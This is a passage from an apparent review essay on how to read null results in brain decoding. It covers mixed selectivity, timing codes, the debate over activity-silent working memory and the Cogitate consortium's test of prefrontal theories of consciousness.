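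The researchers also counted how many ways a linear classifier could divide the 24 conditions into two groups. To do this, they added artificial neurons based on the recorded ones. With enough neurons, the classifier could make all 2²⁴ (about 17 million) possible divisions. With simulated neurons that each responded to only one aspect of the task, it could make fewer than 256.

Nonlinear mixed selectivity makes linear readout more powerful, provided the classifier receives signals from many individual neurons. The low accuracy of fMRI decoding in PFC, typically about 55%, may therefore have more to do with averaging within voxels than with the form of the neural code. Neurons with mixed selectivity have very diverse responses with no clear anatomical arrangement, so a voxel would average away many of their differences. The comparison is indirect, since the neuronal recordings came from trained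 monkeys and most of the fMRI data came from people.

When the monkeys made mistakes in the recall task, linear classifiers could still decode both objects as well as on correct trials. But the number of divisions a linear classifier could make fell sharply, because the nonlinear part of the mixture had weakened. Someone who decoded only the objects would have found no difference between correct and incorrect trials. The researchers suspect that the weaker mixture made it harder for later neurons to produce the right response, but they did not alter the neural activity to test this.

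Mixing features can also prevent every classifier from decoding a content. Pohl and colleagues discuss a response that depends on the exclusive-or of two features. For example, a neuron might fire for left tilts in one task and for right tilts in another. If an experimenter pools equal numbers of trials from both tasks, the neuron's activity carries no information about tilt, so no classifier can decode tilt from it, even though the neuron predicts tilt perfectly within either task. Pohl and colleagues conclude that the neuron represents the combination of tilt and task, and not tilt alone. Pooling tasks to get more trials could therefore produce a misleading null result, even though more trials ought to make a null result more convincing.

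This may be a problem outside PFC too. *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* argues that mixed codes make information more reliable, whether or not the brain reads it linearly, and predicts that these codes are widespread in the brain.

### Codes that depend on timing or on the receiver

A classifier can only use the data the experimenter gives it. Suppose a neuron fires ten times in a second for both left and right tilts, but at even intervals for left and in bursts for right. If the experimenter counts impulses per second, the count is ten for both tilts and no classifier can separate them. The same classifier might succeed if given the exact times of the impulses.

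De-Wit and colleagues list possible neural codes that include the timing of the first impulses after a stimulus, the phase of ongoing activity (its position within a repeating cycle) and synchrony between neurons. They cite a study of how people perceive emotion in faces, which found more information in the phase of brain rhythms than in their strength. A decoder given only the strength would have missed much of that information. fMRI returns one value every second or two, so it could easily miss a code that relied on differences of a few milliseconds.

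Timing can affect how other brain areas respond to a signal, as well as whether an experimenter can decode it. De-Wit and colleagues describe simultaneous recordings from V1 and V4 in which signals from V1 to V4 used a higher frequency than signals from V4 to V1. When the experimenters induced high-frequency activity in V1, activity in V4 increased, and low-frequency activity in V4 had the corresponding effect on V1. If an area responds only to one frequency, an experimenter who ignores frequency could miss the signal the area uses.

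Cases like these show why de-Wit and colleagues define information by its receiver. They also give the example of encryption, in which a sender combines a message with a string of random numbers, the key, so that the result looks like noise to anyone without the key. The exclusive-or example works the same way. Neuron A fires at 10 or 20 equally often for both tilts, so by itself it carries no information about tilt, and neither does B, but together they determine the tilt exactly. Decoding from A alone would give a null result with any classifier and any number of trials, while a neuron connected to both could recover the tilt.

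They go further and write that there is "no such thing as *objective* information". The encryption example doesn't require this. On the statistical definition, A and B jointly carry information about tilt even if nothing receives both signals. How much of that information a receiver can extract depends on the signals it gets and the computations it can perform. The experimenter's classifier is one receiver, and a null result directly shows only what that classifier failed to extract.

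### Matching the classifier to the question

Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky propose that researchers first state their goal and then choose a classifier to suit it. They wrote for people who study artificial networks but based part of their list of goals on work in neuroscience. The first two columns of the table summarise their proposal, and the third gives the implications for null results.

| Goal | Suitable method | What a null result can count against |
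|---|---|---|
| Find out whether the activity predicts the content at all | A classifier with no limit on its flexibility | The presence of the content in the recorded activity |
| Compare different descriptions of the content | Usually a model that predicts activity from each description | The description that fails, though the activity may carry the content in other terms |
| Find activity to alter in a later experiment | Any classifier that finds a target | Very little, since the experiment needs a target |
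| Find out whether later stages could easily use the content | A classifier that imitates those stages | Easy use by receivers of that kind |
| Find out how the activity is organised | A simple classifier that expresses the hypothesis | That particular organisation |

A null result counts directly against the presence of a content only under the first goal, which calls for a flexible classifier and so needs the most data. Most null results in brain decoding come from linear classifiers, which suit the last two goals better. These results directly support the narrower claim that a weighted sum of the recorded signals does not recover the content.

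A linear classifier's failure is evidence that the brain cannot easily use the content only if the brain's own receivers are roughly linear. Ivanova and colleagues ask researchers to justify such restrictions on the classifier explicitly. They also suggest replacing the yes-or-no question with a measure of how easy the content is to extract. One option is minimum description length, which scores content as easier to extract when a short rule can decode it with few errors left to correct. By this measure, the exclusive-or code would be harder to extract than a simple difference in firing rate, but not absent.

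Researchers who want evidence of absence can run both a linear and a flexible classifier on the same recordings. If only the flexible one succeeds, the content is present in a form that the linear one cannot decode. If both fail, the case for absence is stronger, but only to the extent that the flexible classifier could have detected the content if it were present. One way to check this would be to add an artificial exclusive-or signal to the same data and see whether the flexible classifier detects it.

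## Remembered items that could not be decoded

Even the most flexible classifier cannot decode content that the brain does not hold as activity. Working memory, which keeps information in mind for a few seconds, may provide examples. In some experiments, decoding accuracy for a remembered item falls to chance, yet people then answer questions about the item correctly. Their answers show that the brain held the item throughout, either in some form other than ongoing activity or as activity that the decoder missed.

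### The two-item memory task

In 2012 Lewis-Peacock and colleagues gave people two items to remember on each trial, each from a different category (line segments, pronounceable nonwords or words). After a delay, a cue showed which item would be tested first. A second cue after that test was equally likely to point to either item, so people still had to remember the uncued one. According to *Within-Category Decoding of Information in Different Attentional States in Short-Term Memory* (LaRocque, Riggall and colleagues, 2016), classifiers working from fMRI detected both categories at first, but after the first cue they detected only the category of the cued item. An EEG version gave the same result in 2013. Researchers call the cued item "attended" and the other "unattended".

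Rose, LaRocque and colleagues used a similar task with words, faces and directions of motion in *Reactivation of Latent Working Memories with Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation* (2016). After the first cue, evidence for the unattended category fell to the level of a category that had not appeared in the trial. If the second cue pointed to the unattended item, the evidence for it rose again, and people answered accurately.

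Uncued items also affect behaviour before people are asked about them. *Multiple neural states of representation in short-term memory* (LaRocque, Lewis-Peacock and Postle, 2014) reviews experiments in which people had to reject any test item that had not been cued. They were slower to reject an item they had seen earlier in the trial, and this slowing persisted for 5 seconds after the cue.

In another kind of task, memory can also persist after decoding fails. Trübutschek, Marti and colleagues (2017), in *A theory of working memory without consciousness or sustained activity*, briefly flashed a square in one of 20 positions and then masked it. When people reported seeing nothing, they still picked the exact position 22% of the time (chance was 5%), and they did almost as well after a 4-second delay. During the delay, the square's position could be decoded from MEG activity when people had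 seen it, but that activity vanished when they had not.

The classifiers in the early two-item studies were trained to distinguish categories rather than individual items. A classifier that learns what all line segments have in common cannot detect the tilt of one particular segment, which may be all the brain retains of an unattended item. LaRocque and colleagues therefore had eight people remember the directions of two sets of moving dots. They trained a classifier to distinguish three directions in a simpler one-item task, where it was right 45% of the time (chance was 33%), and applied it to the two-item task. They excluded one person whose decoding in the simpler task was below chance.

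The classifier detected the attended direction but not the unattended one. The Bayes factors favoured no trace of the unattended direction by 3.2 to 1 and 4.8 to 1 in the two kinds of trial. On some control trials the cue was uninformative, so people had to keep both directions in mind. Decoding gave good evidence for the direction that would be tested, but the evidence for the other was inconclusive (1.6 to 1).

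The experiment could have missed a weak signal from an unattended item. The researchers estimated that it had about a 95% chance of detecting the signal if it was as strong as an attended item's, 76% if it was half as strong, and 32% if it was a quarter as strong. They also considered whether the brain might hold unattended items in another area or in a different pattern, which a classifier trained on attended items would miss. They trained new classifiers on the two-item task and searched the whole brain, but these classifiers could not decode either item. The attended item was the positive control, and because its decoding was at chance, the search provides almost no evidence about the unattended item.

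### Storage in connections between neurons

Some researchers took these null results as a sign that the brain can store a memory without keeping any neurons active to maintain it. When neurons fire, the connections between them can strengthen briefly, an effect called short-term synaptic plasticity. According to the activity-silent working memory hypothesis, these changed connections hold the item after the firing stops.

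Suppose that remembering a left-tilted grating temporarily strengthens the connections into one group of neurons, A, and remembering a right-tilted one strengthens the connections into another group, B. As long as no signals arrive along these connections, both groups fire at the same resting rate and no classifier can tell the two memories apart. Now suppose an input reaches both groups, adding 10 impulses per second through ordinary connections and 11 through strengthened ones. Group A briefly fires more than B if the memory is of a left tilt, and less if it is of a right tilt, so the response contains information about tilt even though the input does not.

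This suggests an experiment in which researchers "ping" the brain with a stimulus that is the same on every trial and try to decode the memory from the response. Wolff, Ding and colleagues (2015), in *Revealing hidden states in visual working memory using electroencephalography*, compare it to echolocation, in which a bat or a submarine sends out a known sound and learns about its surroundings from the echo. *‘Activity-silent’ working memory in prefrontal cortex* describes earlier recordings from monkeys in which a neutral picture triggered prefrontal activity that differed according to what the animal was remembering.

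### Flashes and magnetic pulses

The best-known pinging experiments are in *Dynamic hidden states underlying working-memory-guided behavior* (Wolff, Jochim and colleagues, 2017). In one of them, 19 people saw two gratings for a quarter of a second and had to remember both tilts. They knew which tilt would be tested first. The researchers could decode this attended tilt from EEG recordings until the end of the 1.2-second window they analysed, but decoding of the other tilt dropped to chance after about half a second. They then flashed a high-contrast shape for a tenth of a second, and could decode the unattended tilt again between about 170 and 310 milliseconds after the flash began.

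In another experiment, 30 people saw two gratings, and a cue told them which one they could forget. The response to the flash revealed the tilt they had kept but not the one they had discarded. Wolff and colleagues concluded that ongoing activity reflects what a person is attending to, while the response to a flash reflects everything the person is still remembering. They thought the flash read the memory without changing it, and in a third experiment, with 20 people, it had no detectable effect on accuracy.

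Rose and colleagues used transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), in which a coil held against the head produces a magnetic pulse that makes neurons in the cortex fire. They gave a single pulse 2 to 3 seconds after the first cue while recording EEG. The unattended category briefly became decodable, then disappeared. The effect was larger when they aimed the pulse at an area that responds more strongly to the unattended category, but some evidence of it remained when they aimed elsewhere. In another experiment, they also gave a pulse after the second cue, when people no longer needed the uncued item, and its category did not become decodable.

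| Experiment | Ping | Item people still needed | Item people no longer needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolff, 30 people | Flash | Cued tilt decodable (p = 0.002) | Not decodable (p = 0.69) |
| Wolff, 19 people | Flash | Unattended tilt decodable (p = 0.011) | First-tested tilt not decodable after a second flash (p = 0.11) |
| Rose, pulse after each cue | TMS | Unattended category decodable (9.8 to 1 against chance) | Not decodable (3.4 to 1 in favour of chance) |

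The magnetic pulse also affected people's answers. If the pulse brings the unattended item back into attention, people should be more likely to mistake that item for the attended one. Rose and colleagues found this effect in a separate experiment, but only in the first test, when the unattended item might still be needed later.

The second pulse always came later in the trial, so the item might have stopped responding because it had been in memory longer, rather than because people no longer needed it. Fulvio and Postle (2020) raised this problem with the comparison in *Cognitive Control, Not Time, Determines the Status of Items in Working Memory*, but favoured the original interpretation.

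Every result in the right-hand column of the table is null, and the claim that discarded items leave no trace depends on these results. *Drifting codes within a stable coding scheme for working memory* reports a similar experiment in which the response to the first flash carried significant information about the cued tilt (p = 0.011) but not about the uncued one (p = 0.051). The two results did not differ reliably (p = 0.69), so the experiment gives no good reason to treat the cued item as present and the uncued one as gone.

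### How a weak active memory could produce the same results

Restored decoding shows that information about the item was somewhere in the brain before the ping, which people's answers had already shown. It does not show that the item was silent, because the ping may have made a weak but active memory easier to detect by strengthening it or reducing the noise around it.

In the example with groups A and B, the three possibilities produce similar decoding results. The signal is how much more A fires than B for a left tilt, and how much more B fires than A for a right tilt. The noise is the standard deviation of this difference from trial to trial.

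| | Signal and noise before the ping | Accuracy before | Signal and noise after the ping | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent memory | 0 and 2 | 50% | 1 and 2 | 69% |
| Active memory, strengthened by the ping | 0.3 and 2 | 56% | 1 and 2 | 69% |
| Active memory, less noise after the ping | 0.3 and 2 | 56% | 0.3 and 0.6 | 69% |

With 100 trials, an experimenter would detect an accuracy of 56% only about 31% of the time. In all three cases, the most likely outcome is a null result before the ping and a much higher accuracy after it. The null result is therefore poor evidence for silent storage, even though silent storage predicts it.

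A computer model confirmed that the second possibility can work. In an fMRI experiment, researchers could again reconstruct a remembered location from brain activity after a cue, and some had taken this as evidence of activity-silent storage. The model stored memories only in groups of neurons that kept themselves active. It reproduced people's performance and the recovery in the fMRI data, because a colour cue that gave no location could still strengthen only the active memory of the item with that colour. The model shows that the recovery does not require silent storage, but it does not show that the brain works in the same way.

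The unattended item may also be active somewhere else. Christophel and colleagues (2018) decoded attended items from early visual, parietal and prefrontal areas, but unattended items from the intraparietal sulcus and the frontal eye fields, regions of the parietal and frontal lobes involved in attention and eye movements. An experimenter who had looked only in visual cortex could have concluded that the unattended item had no active trace.

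*Theoretical distinction between functional states in working memory* cites this result to support a different conclusion, that the brain keeps unattended items in a separate code, possibly in separate areas, so that they do not interfere with the current task. On this view, attended and unattended items differ in kind, not in strength. That may be correct, but a separate code could still consist of ongoing activity. Such a code would explain why classifiers trained on attended items fail, without assuming silent storage.

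### A reanalysis of the flash experiments

Barbosa, Lozano-Soldevilla and Compte (2021), in *Pinging the brain with visual impulses*, reanalysed the data that Wolff and colleagues had made public. The original analysis had used the raw voltage at each electrode. Barbosa and colleagues instead used alpha power (the strength of the brain's rhythms at around 10 cycles per second), because an earlier study had found it better for decoding remembered locations. They could now decode the unattended tilt before the flash and through the delay, but not the discarded tilt.

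Voltage and alpha power may both reflect the same underlying activity but differ in sensitivity. EEG voltages drift slowly, which can hide a weak signal, whereas drift has less effect on measurements of a rhythm's strength, such as alpha power. The two measures might instead reflect different things.

Barbosa and colleagues also looked for the unattended tilt in the voltages with more powerful methods. They smoothed the recordings, averaged the decoding over the 200 milliseconds before the flash, and pooled the trials from all sessions. Decoding of the unattended tilt came close to significance (p = 0.06), but decoding of the discarded tilt did not (p = 0.48). They then separated the sessions with good decoding early in the delay from the rest, since a badly placed electrode or a thick skull could weaken decoding throughout a session. In the good sessions, the unattended tilt was decodable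 across the delay (p = 0.002) and in the last 250 milliseconds before the flash (p = 0.039), but the discarded tilt still was not.

The voltage results are suggestive but not strong. The first is not significant by the usual standard, and the second comes from a selected half of the data, although the researchers used cross-validation so that the selection alone would not produce decoding. The alpha-power result is more convincing because it needed no selection of sessions and the trace lasted throughout the delay. The method also failed to decode the discarded tilt, which makes it less likely that it finds a trace of every tilt.

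Wolff's team and Barbosa's team drew opposite conclusions from the same recordings. Wolff's team took chance-level decoding before the flash as a reason to propose that the brain had stored the item in a different way, while Barbosa's team attributed it to low statistical power and an insensitive measure. The original null result could not settle which team was right, and doing so took a successful decoding attempt.

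### The correction

In *Correction*, Barbosa, Lozano-Soldevilla and Compte (2022) withdrew part of their argument. They removed a small graph that had seemed to show that the flash restored decoding only in sessions where the unattended tilt was already decodable. They called the graph "uninterpretable" and also removed the sentence that described it.

The problem came from baselining, a routine step in which researchers subtract the average voltage in an earlier period, here the 200 milliseconds before the flash, from everything that follows. Suppose an electrode averages 3.2 microvolts in that period when the person is remembering a left tilt and 2.8 when they are remembering a right tilt, and reads 10 after the flash in both cases. Subtracting the baseline gives 6.8 and 7.2. A classifier can now use the voltages after the flash to tell the tilts apart, although the flash produced the same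 voltage for both.

The correction removes the evidence that the flash works only where an active trace already exists. It does not affect the other results, including decoding from alpha power and decoding across the delay in good sessions.

The same artefact may also have affected the original finding. Barbosa and colleagues noted in 2021 that the increase in decoding after the flash appeared in the 2017 data only with baselining during the delay. If the delay had been silent, the baseline would have contained no difference between the tilts, and subtracting it could not have produced one. But if a weak active trace was present, some of the apparent recovery could have come from the subtraction. The averaged baseline may have been easier to decode than the noisy voltage at any single moment before the flash.

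### Evidence that could separate silent from active storage

More null results from the delay period will not help much to distinguish silent from active storage, since both accounts predict them. Researchers have looked for other differences, such as how a ping affects the variation between trials. In simulations of silent storage, a ping reactivated the memory on some trials but not others, which made responses more variable. In simulations of active storage, it made them less variable. Barbosa and colleagues found that flashes had reduced the variability in the EEG data.

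Magnetic pulses had made responses more variable, which fits silent storage. Pulses also affect people's memory performance, whereas flashes seem not to, so the two may work in different ways. Barbosa and colleagues accept that Rose's results may reflect memories recovered from silent traces, but warn that small differences in the coil's position from trial to trial could also have increased the variability.

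A more recent experiment with colours supports the opposite conclusion from their reanalysis. *Maintenance of color memoranda in activity-quiescent working memory states* used preregistered analyses, largely the same as those of Wolff and colleagues, and added decoding from alpha power. People saw two coloured discs, then a cue, then a flash. The researchers could decode both colours from the response to the flash, but only the cued colour from alpha power.

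Silent storage predicts this combination, and decoding the cued colour shows that alpha power can carry information about colour. But the argument again depends on a null result. An unattended item may have a weaker signal than an attended one, so the positive control was probably easier than the test. The result also differs from Wolff's in a way that complicates both accounts, because the flash revealed an uncued item even though the cue had made the other item relevant.

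One could also try to test silent storage by recording from individual neurons, which avoids the blurring of EEG and fMRI. *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations* reports human neurons that fell silent and later became active again for a remembered item. It lists ways the item might have been stored in the meantime, including in the connections between neurons, in the timing of their firing, and in other parts of the brain. Silence in the recorded neurons does not rule out activity in the many neurons that the electrodes missed.

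*Persistent Activity During Working Memory From Front to Back* (Curtis and Sprague, 2021) reviews evidence for active storage from monkey experiments going back to the early 1970s. In these experiments, prefrontal neurons kept firing throughout the delay. The firing was weaker before the animals made mistakes, and slight shifts in it predicted the direction of small errors. This is strong evidence that activity contributes to memory for the item a monkey is about to use. It is weaker evidence about unattended items, because most of these tasks required the animal to remember only one thing.

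Curtis and Sprague also discuss a null result that other methods could check. fMRI usually finds no persistent activity in the human dorsolateral PFC during simple spatial memory tasks, even though monkeys have it in what seems to be the corresponding area. The scanner might be too insensitive to detect it, since only about 10% of the neurons in the monkey area fire during the delay. If so, damage to the human area should impair memory. But patients with damage there remembered locations as accurately as before, provided the damage had spared the precentral sulcus, a groove further back where fMRI does find persistent activity. Damage to the precentral sulcus did impair memory, and TMS in healthy people gave the same pattern. This evidence makes the null result much more credible.

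No equally direct test has separated silent from active storage in the two-item task. The ideal experiment would stop all activity related to the unattended item and check whether the memory survived. Wolff and colleagues hoped future work would measure the strength of connections directly. Barbosa and colleagues recommend studying memories that people have already discarded, because these should have no active trace. They cite evidence that neurons fire more synchronously after a memory task ends, which suggests that a memory can leave a silent trace even when nobody is trying to keep it.

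Finding an active trace of an unattended item would not show that the activity stores it. Connections might hold the item while weak activity reflects it without helping to store it. Barbosa and colleagues accept that changes in connections must coexist with active memories and may support them, but they doubt that people can deliberately keep an item in mind without any activity.

Some researchers now distinguish the two items by their function. Muhle-Karbe, Myers and Stokes (2021), in *A Hierarchy of Functional States in Working Memory*, had 50 people hold two tilts in mind over blocks of 16 decisions, with a tone before each decision indicating which tilt to use. EEG activity during the delay reflected the tilt that people were about to use, and its strength predicted how well they used the evidence in that trial. The other tilt was detectable only in the response to a new stimulus, and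 the strength of that signal was related to how precisely people remembered the tilt over longer periods. Muhle-Karbe and colleagues call the second tilt "functionally latent", a term that would apply whether it was held in connections or in weak activity.

The term "activity-silent" is also used in a weaker sense. In *History bias and its perturbation of the stimulus representation*, Benozzo, Ferrucci and colleagues (2026) recorded neurons in the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys that judged which of two shapes was farther from a reference point. When the first shape of a new trial appeared, a linear classifier at first could not decode how far the previous trial's last shape had been from the reference point. Yet that distance was already affecting how the neurons responded to the new shape, and it became decodable again a little later. Benozzo and colleagues suggest that the neurons may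 have held the distance in an activity-silent state, which they define as the absence of explicit coding, not of activity.

Under this definition, whether a memory is silent depends partly on the decoder. The stronger hypothesis, that the brain can keep a needed item with no active trace, remains open in 2026. It looks doubtful for the gratings in Wolff's experiment, because alpha power revealed a trace of them. It looks more plausible in the cases of the magnetic pulses and the colours.

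## Prefrontal decoding in the dispute over consciousness

Researchers disagree about whether the prefrontal cortex (PFC) must represent whatever a person is conscious of, and much of the evidence comes from attempts to decode those contents from PFC activity. Before one large experiment, supporters of a theory that gives PFC a central role agreed that failing to decode certain contents from PFC would count against the theory. The classifiers failed to decode one of those contents in most of the data, and the two sides disagreed about what the failure meant.

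### The role of PFC in two theories

The brain processes many things that a person never notices. According to global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT), people become conscious of something when a network of distant brain areas suddenly amplifies the signal and makes it available for speech, memory and decisions. Supporters call this amplification "ignition". The prefrontal cortex (PFC) is especially important in this network. If PFC broadcasts what a person sees, its activity should vary with what the person sees.

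Integrated information theory (IIT) ties consciousness to phi, which is roughly a measure of how far a network's effects on itself go beyond what its parts could do separately. Supporters think the dense, grid-like connections at the back of the cortex are better suited to a high phi than the connections in most of the prefrontal cortex (PFC). They therefore expect people could still see faces if PFC stopped working, though perhaps without some abstract aspects of the experience.

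Phi is very hard to measure in a brain, so experimenters mostly test what each theory implies about where conscious contents should appear.

### Earlier null results

In many experiments, people look repeatedly at a barely visible stimulus, and researchers compare the trials on which they see it with those on which they don't. PFC is usually more active when people see the stimulus. Critics of prefrontal theories reply that this activity comes from reporting the stimulus rather than seeing it. *Minority reports* (Michel and Morales, 2019) accepts that the criticism could apply to a well-known experiment from 2001, in which people named a briefly flashed word if they had seen it and otherwise said nothing. But in most later experiments people gave a report either way, so the act of reporting cannot explain the difference by itself. Critics can still say that reporting a stimulus takes more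 thought than reporting that one saw nothing. Some researchers therefore stopped asking for reports, and several of their experiments found no difference in PFC.

In a 2017 reply to these and other null findings, defenders of prefrontal theories argued that many came from fMRI analyses of average activation instead of patterns, and that researchers had often analysed PFC less carefully than visual areas. MVPA studies had decoded visual content from PFC, though the defenders admitted that some results were weak. One was significant only before correction for multiple tests.

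Recordings from monkeys provided stronger evidence. In one experiment, monkeys reported one feature of a pattern and ignored another, yet activity in PFC carried the ignored feature almost as well as the reported one. But the monkeys had to report the ignored feature on other trials, so the experiment does not show that PFC carries features that never matter to the task.

Critics had also cited patients who stayed conscious after surgeons removed much of their frontal lobes. Defenders replied that the removals were incomplete. Images of one famous patient's brain show large parts of the right PFC intact, and in another case surgeons had removed only about a third of the frontal lobes. Patients with near-complete damage on both sides often seem unaware of the world, but they can rarely take formal tests. Smaller injuries leave people able to do visual tasks but can make their confidence ratings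 up to 50% less informative about whether they were right.

The evidence from injuries is hard to interpret in either direction. Confidence ratings measure how well people judge their own perception, which may not be the same as perceiving. A patient who does not respond may be unaware, or may be aware but unable to act.

The complaint about insensitive methods was reasonable, since fMRI decoding accuracy in PFC is typically only a few percentage points above chance. But the same complaint can be used to dismiss almost any null result unless the theory's supporters also name a method whose null result they would accept as evidence against the theory.

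### The Cogitate experiment

The Cogitate Consortium brought together supporters of the two theories and researchers committed to neither, and they agreed on the predictions, the main analyses and the meaning of each outcome before seeing the results. The neutral researchers collected and analysed the data. The results appeared in *Nature* in 2025 as *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

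The researchers scanned 120 of the 256 participants with fMRI, recorded 102 with MEG, and recorded the other 34, patients with epilepsy, from electrodes inside the skull. Participants saw faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds each. The pictures were large and clear, so that a faint stimulus could not explain a null result. Each item faced left, right or forward. Participants pressed a button when they saw particular targets, such as one specific face, and the direction an item faced was never relevant to the task.

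The consortium agreed that GNWT would pass the decoding test only if researchers could decode both an item's category, for at least one pair of categories, and its orientation, for at least one category, from PFC activity. To check that category information did not depend on the task, the researchers trained classifiers on trials where the category was relevant and tested them on trials where it was not, and vice versa. They used a third of the fMRI and MEG data to refine the analyses and reported results from the rest.

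| Content and method | Chance | Posterior cortex | PFC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face or object, intracranial | 50% | over 95% | about 70% |
| Face or object, fMRI | 50% | about 75% | about 60% |
| Face orientation, intracranial | 33% | about 95% | not above chance (BF01 from 5.11 to 8.65) |
| Face orientation, fMRI | 33% | about 45% | not above chance |
| Face orientation, MEG | 33% | about 75% | 35% |

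Averaging small groups of trials before decoding orientation raised accuracy for the intracranial and MEG recordings of posterior cortex, but not for the intracranial recordings from prefrontal cortex.

The MEG result for PFC was statistically very strong, although it looks negligible. The supplement to *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* reports a Bayes factor of almost 12,000 to 1 in favour of decoding above chance. However, the decoded information may not have come from PFC. Researchers have to estimate which part of the brain produced an MEG signal, and strong activity at the back can leak into the estimates for the front.

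The consortium looked for leakage in data from 32 other participants and found mixed evidence. The response to a face peaked about a tenth of a second later in PFC than in posterior areas, which leakage would not explain. But the accuracy of decoding faces versus objects declined gradually from the back of the brain to the front and followed a similar time course everywhere, as it would with leakage. Neither check examined orientation. In its final summary, the consortium called the orientation result for PFC "inconclusive", so GNWT did not clearly fail the decoding test even under the rules agreed in advance.

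### Positive controls and their limits

The experiment had two positive controls. Classifiers decoded face orientation from posterior cortex, so the pictures and analyses could reveal orientation in at least one region. They also decoded category from PFC, so the recordings there contained usable signals. The consortium cited this second result to show that its methods were sensitive.

Neither control tested whether the methods could detect orientation in PFC if it was there. fMRI could detect category in human PFC but miss orientation, just as it detected viewpoint but missed identity in the monkey's face patch AL.

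The experiment also produced two null results for contents that were very probably present. Classifiers could not decode the orientation of objects from posterior cortex with intracranial recordings or fMRI, but they could with MEG. A related intracranial analysis, which compared how similar the activity patterns were for different pictures, detected the identity of objects, letters and letter-like shapes in posterior cortex, but not the identity of faces. The visual system must distinguish individual faces, because participants recognised the target faces. The same analysis found no identity information in PFC, but this is very weak evidence that PFC does not represent face identity, because the method also missed it in visual areas.

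### The strength of the orientation result

The intracranial Bayes factors favour chance by between 5.11 and 8.65 to 1, which is conventionally considered moderate evidence. However, they compare chance with an alternative in which every accuracy from 0% to 100% is equally likely, and such a wide range inflates the support for chance.

A simplified calculation shows how much this can matter. The intracranial analysis used about 160 face trials. If they were independent, a classifier that got 60 of them right (37.5%) would have a BF01 of about 5.7 by this method. Yet that score is 1.5 times as probable if the true accuracy is 40% as it is if the true accuracy is at chance. A score about as far below chance would give a similar Bayes factor, so we cannot tell from the Bayes factors alone whether PFC showed a small hint of orientation or none. The real analysis was more complicated because it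 averaged accuracy across the three orientations and over repeated rounds of cross-validation.

Even at face value, these Bayes factors favour chance accuracy, and the evidence for absence also depends on detectability (q). The earlier formula gives these ratios in favour of absence:

| Detectability (q) | BF01 of 5.11 | BF01 of 8.65 | Limit with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
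| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 3.6 | 4.9 | 10 |

Results from posterior cortex give a rough estimate of q. The intracranial classifiers detected orientation there for three of the four kinds of picture, so Laplace's rule gives (3 + 1) / (4 + 2), or 0.67. This is probably too high for PFC, where neurons with similar preferences seem to be less clustered than in visual areas.

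Uneven electrode coverage is a smaller problem than it might appear. Doctors had placed the 576 prefrontal electrodes in 29 patients to locate seizures, so the electrodes sampled PFC unevenly and could easily miss content confined to one small patch. But GNWT implies that the workspace makes conscious contents widely available, so at least some electrodes should have been near neurons that carried them.

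The mixing of neurons is a more serious problem, because each electrode picks up the combined activity of a large population. If neurons that prefer left-facing and right-facing faces are evenly mixed, their signals would mostly cancel out, as in a voxel. All three recording methods sum the activity of many neurons and would tend to miss the same contents, so using all three helps less than it seems to. A detectability of 0.5 therefore seems generous, and even that value would make the intracranial result favour absence by less than 2 to 1.

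The fMRI result is stronger evidence that accuracy was at chance, but inferring from it that the representation is absent has the same weakness. For faces and objects, accuracy in PFC was 10 percentage points above chance, compared with 25 in posterior cortex. If orientation followed the same proportion, accuracy in PFC would be about 38%. With 73 people in the final analysis, an average of 38% would be hard to miss if it occurred at the same spot in everyone. But the main fMRI analysis ran a separate classifier at each small location and compared the same locations across people, and prefrontal patches vary in position from person to person. The Bayes factors supported chance in 34 to 55% of prefrontal voxels, depending on the region, and supported decoding in 1 to 9%. The rest were inconclusive.

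### The replies from both sides

In a reply in the supplement, Stanislas Dehaene, one of the main developers of GNWT, argues that PFC represents a conscious object with millions of neurons whose preferences are intermingled. He says that fMRI, MEG and large electrodes pool too many of these neurons to reveal the details. On this view, successfully decoding faces and objects matters more than failing to decode orientation. Weighing the results this way is legitimate when detectability is low, because a method that often misses information that is present can still be trusted when it finds some.

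The theory's defenders had made much the same argument in 2017, so it was not invented to rescue the theory, and recordings from single neurons in monkeys support it. But it is somewhat inconsistent with the agreement made before the experiment, when the leaders of both camps accepted this combination of methods as the most conclusive available. If supporters of GNWT already expected orientation to be hard to decode from PFC, they had little reason to make successful decoding a condition for passing.

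Dehaene also doubts that participants were ever aware of the orientation, because it never mattered to them. If they weren't, GNWT would not predict finding it in PFC. It seems unlikely that people could look straight at a large face and have no impression of which way it was turned, but experimenters could test this by stopping a few trials without warning and asking.

The consortium considered a different null result more damaging to GNWT. The theory's supporters had predicted a burst of activity in PFC when a picture appeared and another when it disappeared, with the content stored silently in between. They therefore did not expect to decode the picture from PFC the whole time it was on the screen, and the intracranial classifiers could decode it only between about 0.2 and 0.4 seconds after it appeared. But none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes in the planned analysis showed both bursts,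 and BF01 was above 3 for every one.

This null result has better controls than the one for orientation. Many prefrontal electrodes responded when the same pictures appeared, and the same analysis found responses in visual areas to both appearance and disappearance. A later exploratory analysis found one prefrontal electrode with a burst for each event, but the bursts came earlier than predicted. Dehaene replies that people may have stopped thinking about the picture before it vanished, and suggests making its disappearance more interesting, for example by having the object move behind a screen.

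Supporters of IIT had predicted that decoding would work best in posterior cortex and that adding PFC would not improve it. Both predictions held in the intracranial and MEG data. But before the experiment, they had classed the decoding test as non-critical for IIT. The theory concerns intrinsic information, which arises from the effects of a network's parts on one another, whereas a decoder measures what an outside observer can extract. Under IIT, a brain area could therefore carry a lot of information that an experimenter can decode and still contribute nothing to consciousness.

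That reason is principled, but it also applies to failures to decode. If decodability reveals little about the information that matters to IIT, then low decodability in PFC is weak evidence that PFC contributes nothing to consciousness. The IIT supporters nevertheless cited the failure to decode orientation from PFC as support for their view that posterior areas are enough for consciousness.

That adding PFC did not improve decoding also cannot separate the theories. PFC receives its information about a picture mostly through visual areas, so adding it to a decoder that already has good recordings from those areas improves accuracy little. Under GNWT, too, PFC broadcasts visual information rather than adding to it. The consortium therefore counted this result as compatible with both theories.

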